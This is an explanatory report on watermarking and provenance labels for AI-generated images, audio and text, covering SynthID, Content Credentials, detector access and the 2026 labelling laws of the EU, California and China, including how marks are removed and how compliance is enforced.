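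Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory worked on C2PA's study of harms and directs WITNESS, a human rights group that has built camera tools of this kind. Apple briefed Gregory before the launch.

The feature works only on two expensive phones, and only if the owner turns it on. Apple said that at launch iPhone users could not take Reference Images in the EU or use the feature at all in China. Apple also both issues and checks the records, so viewers depend on Apple's honesty and competence.

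Someone could still cheat by photographing a screen. Apple runs a secret fraud check on the raw data, but Gregory points out that Apple doesn't specify in its technical paper whether the check looks for pictures of screens.

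## SynthID, a watermark shared by several AI companies

A screenshot removes Content Credentials from a picture but copies a watermark along with the pixels. Google DeepMind announced its watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao have since adopted it, and in October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for the watermark.

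### Writing and reading the mark

SynthID marks an image after the generator has finished it, so the same software works with any company's generator. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), the Google DeepMind team behind the system, describe two neural networks that they train together. The encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels. The decoder examines an image and produces a score, which is high if it finds those changes. During training the researchers crop, compress or recolour the images before the decoder sees them. Training then minimises the average of

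ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is an image, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and τ a random edit. The penalty ℓ applies when the decoder misses a mark (the first term) or detects one that isn't there (the second). The distance *d* measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and the limit ε keeps the mark invisible. Raising ε would make the mark more resistant to edits but easier to notice.

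The version Google offers to partners can also hide in the image a 136-bit message that can show whose mark it is.

### Missed marks and false alarms

Someone has to set the minimum decoder score at which an image counts as watermarked. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more real photographs.

Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by running the decoder on images they know to be unmarked. Suppose four of 9,999 such images score at least as high as the image being checked. The chance of an unmarked image scoring that high is then about (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. If Google tolerates false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images, the software reports a mark. It can also compare the image's score with those of marked images, and give no result when the evidence is unclear.

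*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the public detector's help page includes a warning that false alarms happen in very rare cases, but no rate. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms for every million unmarked images.

The best available figures come from Google DeepMind's own tests of the partner version. The team marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of edit, and compared SynthID with seven other watermarks, setting every detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images.

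| Edit | Marks SynthID found | Marks the best rival found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Cropping, rotation and similar, harshest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined, harshest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

A Meta model was the best rival on every edited set. Google chose the edits and had trained SynthID to withstand edits like these, so the comparison probably makes SynthID look better than it is. The tests covered ordinary editing but not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) saw SynthID's detector miss a Google AI image after somebody had photographed it on a screen.

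### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and when several words would do equally well, it picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermarking model makes that choice using numbers calculated from a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the word choices match them more often than they would by chance.

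In SynthID's text version, candidate words compete in several rounds, and the key determines their scores. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tried it on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, and that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

Short passages contain too few free word choices to test reliably. As an invented example, ordinary text might agree with the key in half of its free choices and marked text in 70%. In a passage with 20 free choices, marked text would agree about 14 times, but ordinary text would agree at least that often in about 6% of cases. With 200 choices, marked text would agree about 140 times, which ordinary text would practically never do. The model has little freedom in wording facts and computer code, so they carry less of the mark.

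Editing removes some of the marked words, and a complete rewrite or a translation by another program removes them all. But if Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose the words, so a positive result doesn't show who did the original writing. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) warns that every text watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing and that error rates may be too high for many uses.

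Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID's method, to comply with EU law. It is doing so worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text in the EU that October. According to *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly held back in 2024, partly because a watermark might reduce use of ChatGPT. A legal duty weakens that objection, because customers who dislike watermarks can't avoid them by switching to another large provider.

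The companies watermark text with the same method but use different keys. Anthropic's key can't identify text from other companies' models, so a teacher with a suspicious essay would have to ask each company separately. Anthropic says it will soon offer a checking service. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that nobody but Anthropic can confirm the result.

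### How competitors came to use Google's mark

Nvidia was Google's first SynthID partner. Google's May 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, says the two companies had agreed earlier that year to watermark videos from Nvidia's Cosmos models. OpenAI joined on 19 May 2026, starting with images, and added audio in July. It was already attaching Content Credentials, and it expects each method to make up for the other's weaknesses. When OpenAI joined, Google also named Kakao and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as adopters.

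Google's lists of SynthID partners don't quite match. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), published in July 2026, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the public detector, which opened in October, recognises media only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon".

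The July list names companies that Google was working with, while the October list names those whose marks the website can already read, which explains why Apple is missing from the October list. ElevenLabs' absence is harder to explain, since Google had called it an adopter in May. Either the company had not started marking its audio or the website could not yet read the marks.

### Billions of marks, few checks

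Between May and October 2026, the number of images and videos Google had marked rose from more than 100 billion to 180 billion, and the amount of marked audio rose from 60,000 years to 240,000 years. Google was adding marks to more than 500 million images and videos a day, but people make only about 1 million checks a day through its products. Most viewers will therefore learn about a mark only if a platform or browser looks for it automatically.

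Other companies can't use the public website to screen every upload, because users must sign in, Google limits the number of checks per day, and the terms forbid bulk checking by software. A small social network that wanted to do this would presumably need a separate agreement with Google. OpenAI lets outside software use its checker, but that tool recognises only OpenAI's own media.

### The case for a secret detector, and its cost

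The limits help protect the mark, because an attacker with unlimited checks could test altered files as freely as the owner of a Blu-ray player can. Gowal and colleagues say that marks become particularly easy to remove once the decoder is public, so they aim to make attacks impractical for people who can't see inside the system. Young and colleagues recommend further safeguards before a company makes any detector public, such as using several watermarks at once.

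Mistakes in the mark itself are also hard to repair, because Google can update its decoder but can't change the marks in billions of images already online.

Because of this secrecy, everyone depends on Google. Google sets the detection threshold, decides which companies the detector covers, and competes with those companies. If the detector wrongly flags a real photograph, the photographer can't repeat the test independently. Google has a similar conflict of interest with website certificates, but anyone can check a certificate's signature. For OpenAI's images and audio, people can also use OpenAI's own checker.

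Outsiders have found faults in open watermarks that they would struggle to find in SynthID. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 12 openly available watermarking methods. The detector for Adobe's TrustMark reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Companies can reduce such errors by checking for the specific message they expect. Running the same test on SynthID would take thousands of uploads, and the ban on bulk checking rules that out.

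### Rival schemes and a neutral operator

Several companies launched or expanded checkers of their own in 2026. The table draws mainly on the EBU's comparison from that September.

| Checker | What it looks for | Whose media it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao |
| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials | OpenAI (images and audio) |
| Meta | its own Content Seal watermark | Meta |
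| TikTok | invisible watermarks and Content Credentials | tools owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company |
| Nvidia | statistical traces in the video, with no watermark | any generator, in principle |

Someone who suspects a picture is AI-generated may therefore have to try several websites. The tools also differ in quality. In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Nvidia's detector is for newsrooms and content moderators. The EBU had mixed results with the demo.

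C2PA keeps a list of methods for reconnecting a file with its lost provenance record. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks on it in September 2026. The list helps software identify which method a file uses, but it doesn't provide a detector that reads them all. EU law requires marks that work across companies as far as technically feasible, which may lead rivals to use fewer schemes.

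Researchers have suggested ways to depend less on a single company. Gowal and colleagues want to develop watermarks that anyone could check with cryptographic signatures, without needing a secret. Young and colleagues call for research into a shared store of signed records from many companies, which could be held centrally or spread among several operators. Fábrega and colleagues argue that governments could help bring about independent testing of companies' tools.

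None of these is a plan for a neutral body to run the detector. Independent testing would be the easiest to introduce. A laboratory could examine SynthID under a confidentiality agreement and publish its error rates while Google continued to run the detector. This would resemble the unannounced re-checks that improved pollution audits in Gujarat, provided that Google neither chose nor paid the laboratory.

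### Removal and forgery

Young and colleagues cite experiments that removed invisible watermarks from images and audio almost every time, with little loss of quality. They conclude that skilled attackers can still remove even the best ones. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks.

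Much of this work attacked openly available watermarks, so the success rates may not apply to SynthID. Gowal and colleagues still accept that perfect security is impossible. The EBU notes that people have published tools said to remove SynthID, but it gives no success rates. Record companies had the same problem when they tried to watermark music, because one unmarked copy could supply everyone. A deceiver can also use a generator that adds no watermark.

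A forged watermark makes a real photograph appear to be AI-made. Researchers have copied some open-source watermarks from one image to another. SynthID's encoder makes each mark depend on the image it is hidden in, which is meant to prevent such copying. Gowal and colleagues also suggest comparing a suspicious image with a database of fingerprints of images the company's generators made.

A real photograph can come under doubt even if nobody forges a watermark. Google's detector reports that AI "made or edited" a file but can't distinguish between the two, so a news photograph lightly edited with Google's tools can get the same result as a wholly invented scene.

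### When the record and the watermark disagree

An AI image can carry both a watermark that identifies it as AI-made and a valid signed record that doesn't mention AI. C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to declare that AI made an image, so the record may list only a later edit, and software that reads only the record will find nothing wrong.

Nemecek and colleagues created such files to see whether software could detect them. They generated 500 images, watermarked them with Meta's Pixel Seal, and attached signed records, some of which left out the AI origin. Before signing some of the images, they compressed them, cropped them, or simulated a screenshot. A program that compared the watermark with the signed record classified all 3,500 test files correctly.

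The perfect score came under favourable conditions, because the researchers had added the marks themselves, knew which message to look for, and did not try to remove them. If someone had removed the mark, only the misleading record would have remained. Still, the check is simple, and Nemecek and colleagues knew of no service that performed it. OpenAI's checker and the Gemini app already read both signals. To compare them, a social platform would have to run a watermark detector on every upload, which for SynthID would require Google's cooperation.

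### Microsoft's advice on combining the methods

Young and colleagues spent several months of 2025 working out which combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints give reliable answers. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in signed records.

They recommend showing the public a result only when the file still has a valid signed record, or when the record is missing but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it. They advise leaving fingerprints to investigators, because similar images can produce the same code and a person should check each match. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermarks and fingerprints together identified only 69% of the altered image copies in their test.

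Recovering the signed record would also reduce the need to trust whoever runs the detector. A dishonest operator could still claim to find nothing, but it could not forge a record signed by OpenAI. Google's public site lacks this protection because it reports only whether the watermark is there.

Young and colleagues expect governments and other advanced attackers to defeat all three methods. Even in ordinary use, if a file has lost its record and the watermark doesn't lead to a stored copy, a platform that followed their advice strictly would show no label, even when the watermark correctly identified an AI image. They do allow platforms to display this weaker evidence if viewers can clearly tell it apart from the stronger kind.

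## Labelling laws in the European Union, California and China

On 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California began to require AI companies to mark their output, which companies in Europe and America had until then done by choice. China had made marking compulsory eleven months earlier, and South Korea, India and Vietnam introduced labelling rules in early 2026.

The EU, Californian and Chinese laws all distinguish a hidden mark, which software reads, from a visible label, which people see. The maker of the AI generator has to add the hidden mark, but the laws differ on who must show the label.

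| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026, with platforms following on 1 January 2027 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | images, audio, video, text | images, audio, video | all AI-generated content |
| Who shows a visible label | organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts | large platforms, from 2027 | generators, platforms and users |
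| Penalty | up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | set by other laws |

### The EU law and its voluntary code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI generators, to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use those generators, must tell their audience when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest (Slaughter and May, *Transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026).

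People who use AI privately do not count as deployers, so someone who posts a fake picture of a politician as a joke does not have to label it under Article 50. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a business must visibly label a minor AI touch-up only if the result is a deepfake or a text covered by Article 50.

The hidden marks have to be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable" as far as technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that the law does not define these four words or specify who decides what is feasible. IPTC thinks no existing method meets all four requirements.

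Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. IPTC's account of the code lists what providers promise when they sign it:

- They put a signed, time-stamped record in the file's metadata showing whether AI made or altered the content. The code names no format, but IPTC thinks only Content Credentials fit the description.
- They add an invisible watermark.
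- They keep existing marks when somebody feeds marked content into their generator, and their terms forbid users to strip marks on purpose.
- They give the public a free way to check whether content came from their generator.
- By 2 February 2027 they make their detectors work together.

Under the last promise, people would not have to try each company's detector in turn. Companies can adopt a shared standard that passes the file to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the file that names the detector to use. A screenshot would remove a signpost stored in metadata.

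Under an amendment to the AI Act, makers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Regulators have had almost no time since that deadline to act against them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

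### Who has signed the code

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and the avatar company Synthesia signed as providers.

Several large companies did not, including Adobe, Amazon, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the image companies Midjourney and Stability AI, the video companies Runway and HeyGen, the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno, and the company behind the chatbot Grok. Adobe's absence is the most surprising, because it helped found C2PA, whose format is the only one that IPTC thinks fits the code.

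The number of signatures is a poor measure of coverage. The providers' section lists the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council alongside Google. The Commission also accepts signatures there from companies that sell marking and detection tools. A company that hasn't signed may still mark its output, as Adobe does with Content Credentials.

AI companies that don't sign the code are still bound by the law, and regulators can fine them for breaking it. Countries that ignored the toothfish scheme, by contrast, faced no formal penalty. Companies that don't sign also can't use the easier way to show compliance that the Commission offers signatories.

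### California's law, rewritten after eight weeks

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. The version that took effect on 2 August 2026 covered generators with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The makers of these generators had to hide a mark in every image, video and audio file, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector.

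On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the bill removed the million-user threshold, so the act now covers anyone who makes a generator that is publicly accessible in the state. The bill also dropped the visible-label option, possibly because of a concern, stated in its preamble, that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust.

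The bill's text (CalMatters, 2026) requires the hidden mark to identify the company and the version of its system, give the time and date, carry a unique identifier, and show whether the system made or altered the content. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, a test that metadata alone would probably not meet.

Generators don't have to mark a file that they have only cropped, resized, sharpened or recoloured. That should keep some lightly edited news photographs from getting the same mark as an invented scene.

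From 1 January 2027 the act also applies to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. A second bill, also published by CalMatters, sets out their duties. They must check the content they distribute for provenance data, show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly strip it from files that people upload or download. LinkedIn reads Content Credentials but removes them from the pictures it displays, a practice it would apparently have to change.

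Article 50 has no equivalent duty for platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings for AI content only as one of the measures that very large platforms can use to reduce risks. California's rules could therefore do more than the EU's to bring a generator's hidden mark to viewers' attention. The state will also impose duties on sites that host downloadable models and, from 2028, on camera makers.

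Only government lawyers, such as the attorney general, can sue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went a whole year without a detector would owe about $1.8 million if a court treated that as one violation a day, which is a small sum for a large AI company. The total could be far higher if each unmarked image counted as a violation, but the law is unclear on that point. SB 1000 also ended any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows.

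### China's rules for everyone in the chain

China's labelling measures come from four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A mandatory technical standard called GB 45438-2025 accompanies them. Together they give duties to almost everyone who handles AI content, as OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes:

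- Generators put a hidden label in the metadata of everything they make, and a visible one on content that could confuse the public.
- App stores check that an AI app can label its output before they list it.
- Platforms read the hidden label and show users a notice. They also add a notice if the user declares the content AI-made, or if the platform itself finds traces of AI.
- Users declare AI content when they post it.

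Under China's measures, the visible label can be small. Text may carry a raised "AI" in the corner, like a trademark sign, and audio may carry "AI" in Morse code. Users can ask for a version without the visible label, for example for professional work, but the provider must leave the hidden label in place and keep a log for at least six months. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or concealing labels (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

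In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology management bureau, explained that regulators chose metadata over watermarks because many small websites could not handle watermarking. To save platforms money, the hidden label records only the last platform that distributed the file, a weakness it shares with diamond certificates.

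Yu also writes that platforms have no mandatory duty to detect AI content, while OCPL describes detection as an obligation. The two accounts may differ less than they seem, because platforms must label the AI content they recognise, but no binding standard sets how much of it they must recognise.

### A year of enforcement in China

Official figures suggest that companies complied quickly. Yu reports that within four months the largest AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and the largest platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. The gap doesn't show how much the platforms missed, because people never post most of what a chatbot writes. In a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, 76% of respondents had noticed more labels a month after the rules began, and 60% thought the labels helped.

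In February 2026 the CAC reported action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed under the rules. In March regulators told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools (Yicai Global, 2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) records a larger action by early May.

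In April the CAC turned to the companies that make the generators, penalising the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina and the character app Maoxiang for missing labels, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). China Daily reports that the CAC summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible. The reports mention no fines. The draft measures contained no penalties and left the CAC to rely on other laws, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*.

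These campaigns reached a small part of the traffic. OCPL cites one that cleared 960,000 items in two months, or about 16,000 a day, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. Most of those videos presumably aren't unlabelled AI content, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall. But OCPL still reports many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in June. That evidence comes from browsing, and nobody appears to have audited Chinese platforms as Indicator audited American ones.

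Platforms also mislabel human work as AI. Digital artists now livestream themselves at work to prove that they made their pictures, and some writers complain that platforms flag text they wrote from popular templates. OCPL argues that such mistakes push honest users towards tools for evading detection. Pictures that AI has only partly edited are especially hard to classify. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images scored only 55% when AI had changed just part of a real one.

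Commercial motives also affect compliance. Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' pictures but lets paying subscribers omit them, using an exemption meant for professional use as a selling point. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible labels, and taking a screenshot removes the hidden one. Rednote, on the other hand, handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April, because automated accounts threaten the human contact its users come for. OCPL concludes that what users see depends as much on each platform's business interests as on the law.

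### Thirteen companies and their detectors

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS tested whether AI companies had built the detectors that the new rules call for. The 13 companies they chose, each with more than a million monthly users, were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Mistral, Midjourney, Grok, TikTok, Synthesia, HeyGen, ElevenLabs and Suno.

Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every image made by its own company's generator. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in total.

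The missing detectors look like a breach of California's law, which had no grace period. The EU position was less clear, because the AI Act requires only that content be detectable, older generators had until December to comply, and the promise to provide a free detector binds only those who signed the code. SB 1000 has since made compliance easier in California by letting a company send users to someone else's detector that can read its marks. A small firm that uses Content Credentials could presumably point to an existing checker.

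The detectors' mistakes are harder to excuse because each company knew which mark to look for. Indicator also reports that, in a Reuters test, Meta's detector missed 22 of 40 Meta images cropped to between a third and a half of their original size. Cropping is one of the most common edits people make to pictures, so a mark that it destroys is not "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

### Who checks the companies

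Providers mostly check their own compliance. Signatories of the EU code document how they comply, according to the law firm PLMJ, and the code discusses error rates but sets no limits on them. California's act doesn't provide for outside audits, and enforcement depends on a government lawyer noticing a problem and deciding to sue. In China the CAC inspects companies, but it also helped write the rules and publishes the evidence that they work. Its figures count labels and removals but don't show what share of AI content is labelled.

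The European Commission's AI Office supervises makers of general-purpose AI models. White & Case notes that the July amendment extended the office's powers to some of the generators those companies build and to AI systems that form part of very large platforms. The office could run the kind of test that Indicator and WITNESS ran and, unlike them, could follow up with an investigation.

Public detectors make such re-checks easy. An auditor can generate a few hundred images, crop and compress them, upload them to the company's own tool and publish the results. Gujarat's inspectors had to visit a factory to make an equivalent check.

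Companies can still limit how often outsiders use a detector. California requires companies to offer a detector that other software can call directly, but allows reasonable limits to prevent misuse. Google's ban on bulk checking helps protect SynthID from attackers, but also makes it harder for auditors to measure the detector's errors. Regulators could resolve this by requiring companies to give approved auditors more checks than the public gets.

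### Would one country's mark count in another?

The EU code and California's act are similar enough that one file can satisfy both. China's standard requires a different kind of record, and *AI Identity* (2026) lists that record's fields.

| | EU code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hidden mark records | whether AI made or altered the content, and usually when | company, system and version, time, unique identifier, whether AI made or altered the content | company code, content number, time |
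| Digital signature | required | not named, but the mark must work with industry standards | optional |
| Watermark | required | not named, but the mark must be very hard to remove | optional |

A picture from ChatGPT carries a SynthID watermark and Content Credentials, a signed record of the type that the EU code describes. From January 2027, large platforms in California will have to look for that record and display what it shows. The same picture posted on Weibo has no Chinese label, so a notice appears only if the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, or if Weibo detects traces of AI or chooses to read a foreign format.

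A picture labelled by a Chinese generator may not meet the rules in California or the EU. California lets platforms ignore data that doesn't comply or work with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". China's national standards agency is an established body and every large Chinese platform uses its format, so a lawyer could argue that the Chinese label qualifies. The platforms' duty has not started, so no court has considered the question. In the EU, an unsigned label without a watermark would fall short of the code. It might still count as a machine-readable mark under Article 50, though hardly as a robust one.

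A generator could write both records into one file, but the company would have to add the Chinese label before signing, because adding it to a signed file would normally invalidate the signature. A Chinese platform that updates the label with its own name could still break the signature. The platform could avoid this by signing the file again, or the original signer could prevent it by leaving that part of the file out of the hash, as Google did with the location on the Pixel 10 Pro.

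Unmarked content also crosses borders. OCPL points out that the overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 adds no watermark by default. People in China can reach it through software that hides their location, then post the videos on Chinese platforms. OCPL thinks that closing this gap would require countries to coordinate their provenance standards. Yu says that China still has work to do, including getting its platforms to recognise one another's hidden labels.

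## AI generators that no labelling agreement reaches

Few AI companies fall outside the scope of the labelling laws. The EU's marking duty covers any company that offers a generator to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and California's act now covers every generator that the public can use in the state. But many generators don't mark their output, and regulators have little power over someone who generates pictures on a home computer.

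### Fifty image generators

The broadest count, which predates these duties, is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), also known as *Missing the Mark*. It tested 50 popular image generators: 10 from companies with their own models, 30 services from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and 10 models or apps from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

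They asked each generator for at least two pictures, one of "A PhD student" and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the generator refused to draw Trump. They then read the metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could get, and searched each company's documentation and any available code for mentions of marking.

| Type of generator | Tested | Added a hidden mark to at least some pictures |
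|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| Service that uses another company's model and says so | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Service that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Of the 50 generators, 19 (38%) marked their pictures, though five of those marked only some. Six relied entirely on ordinary metadata. Only four automatically put a visible label on the fake photograph.

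The survey tallied generators rather than pictures, so an obscure app counts as much as ChatGPT. It may also have missed marks that companies neither disclose nor let outsiders detect. Several large companies have since adopted SynthID. But nobody appears to have repeated the survey since marking became compulsory, and the August 2026 test by Indicator and WITNESS covered only companies with more than a million monthly users. It is therefore uncertain what the smaller services do now.

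### Four kinds of outsider

Some companies run their own model and choose not to mark its output. Leonardo.Ai, an Australian company, added no mark to pictures from its Phoenix model. Canva added one when it used a Leonardo.Ai model in its own design tool, so the technology was not an obstacle. Companies may fear losing customers. Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users said a watermark would put them off ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave other reasons for holding back its text watermark, including the stigma for people who use a chatbot because they are not native speakers.

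Other companies are beyond regulators' practical reach. Leaving aside Hugging Face, only 3 of the 40 services in the survey had a provider listed in an EU country. EU law applies to the rest if they serve Europeans, but a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a small app company with no European office. One such app, Monet, from the Turkish company Appnation, added no hidden mark and had a visible label only in its free version.

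Many small services depend on someone else's model. Hotpot, for example, used a Stable Diffusion model from the British company Stability AI and added no mark to its pictures, although Stability AI marked the pictures made on its own website.

People can also run open-weight models themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five of the most downloaded image models, including FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, through Hugging Face's own interface and found no mark in any of the pictures.

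Leonardo.Ai, Appnation and Hotpot's owner are not on the European Commission's November 2026 list of companies that signed the EU code. The list doesn't show whether they mark their output today. Black Forest Labs has signed, and so has PixAi, a small image service.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

A company that runs its own generator controls the whole process. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, only produce a probability for each possible next word. A separate program picks the word, using a secret key to add the watermark. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenMarkX* that someone who downloads the weights also chooses this program, and can use one without a key. Image watermarks are often even easier to avoid, because many systems add them after the picture is finished.

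Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both built a watermarking step into software for some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues detected this watermark in the output of six services, but not in the output of many others that used the same companies' models. The others may have used different software that never had the step, with no intent to deceive anyone.

Generators outside any labelling agreement pose a different problem from stripping, because a picture made on a home computer may never have had a provenance record or watermark to remove.

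### Training the mark into the weights

Researchers have therefore tried to make the model itself produce marked output, whatever software runs it. Image models like Stable Diffusion generate a picture in compressed form, and a decoder then turns it into pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes Stable Signature, the best-known method, which retrains the decoder until a matching detector can read a fixed code in every picture. Since only the decoder adds the mark, someone with an unmarked decoder for the same model could presumably swap it in.

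For text, the usual method trains a copy of the model to imitate a watermarked original. At each word, the secret key selects part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and the original favours the selected words slightly. Training adjusts the copy to minimise the sum, over all positions in the training text, of

KL( *w*(*p*₀) ‖ *p* )

Here *p*₀ is the original's probabilities for the next word, *w* raises the probabilities of the favoured words, and *p* is the copy's probabilities. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When the sum is small, the copy uses the favoured words unusually often even when run with ordinary software, and a detector with the key can count them.

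People rarely use open-weight models exactly as published. They compress them to fit smaller computers, merge two models by averaging their weights, or fine-tune them by training them further on a particular subject. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested existing text watermarks against such changes in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Most withstood some of the changes, especially compression, but none was durable. One method, labelled "Unremovable", depends on a layer that no prominent open model has, so a user can switch it off.

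Later methods make watermarks more durable. Xue and colleagues trained their watermark to resist the kind of change that tends to erase it. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, 2026) repeatedly merged the model with its unwatermarked original during training and taught the merged model to keep the watermark.

| Study | Change to the marked model | Marked texts detected | False alarms allowed |
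|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | none | 92% | 1% |
| | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 70% | 5% |
| | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 37% | 5% |
| | merged half and half with an unmarked model | 57% | 5% |
| Scharff and colleagues | none | 98% | 1% |
| | fine-tuned, then tested on the same subject | 15–25% | 1% |
| | fine-tuned, then tested on other subjects | 28–40% | 1% |

The older methods that Xue and colleagues tested did worse, detecting at most 23% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. Even the improved detection rates are too low for labelling individual texts. If 100 out of 1,000 texts came from the model after that much fine-tuning, the detector would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 that people wrote.

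Scharff and colleagues' training raised detection after one common type of merging by an average of 25 percentage points. Merging can erase a mark by accident, and Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. The training doesn't solve the problem for fine-tuning, which is just as common. For images, *AuthenLoRA* (2025) tested a mark built into the small add-on files that give an image model a particular style, and the mark withstood heavy compression.

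A durable mark would also do nothing about the unmarked models people have already downloaded. Record companies faced the same problem with the CDs already in people's homes.

### What the EU code asks of open-weight developers

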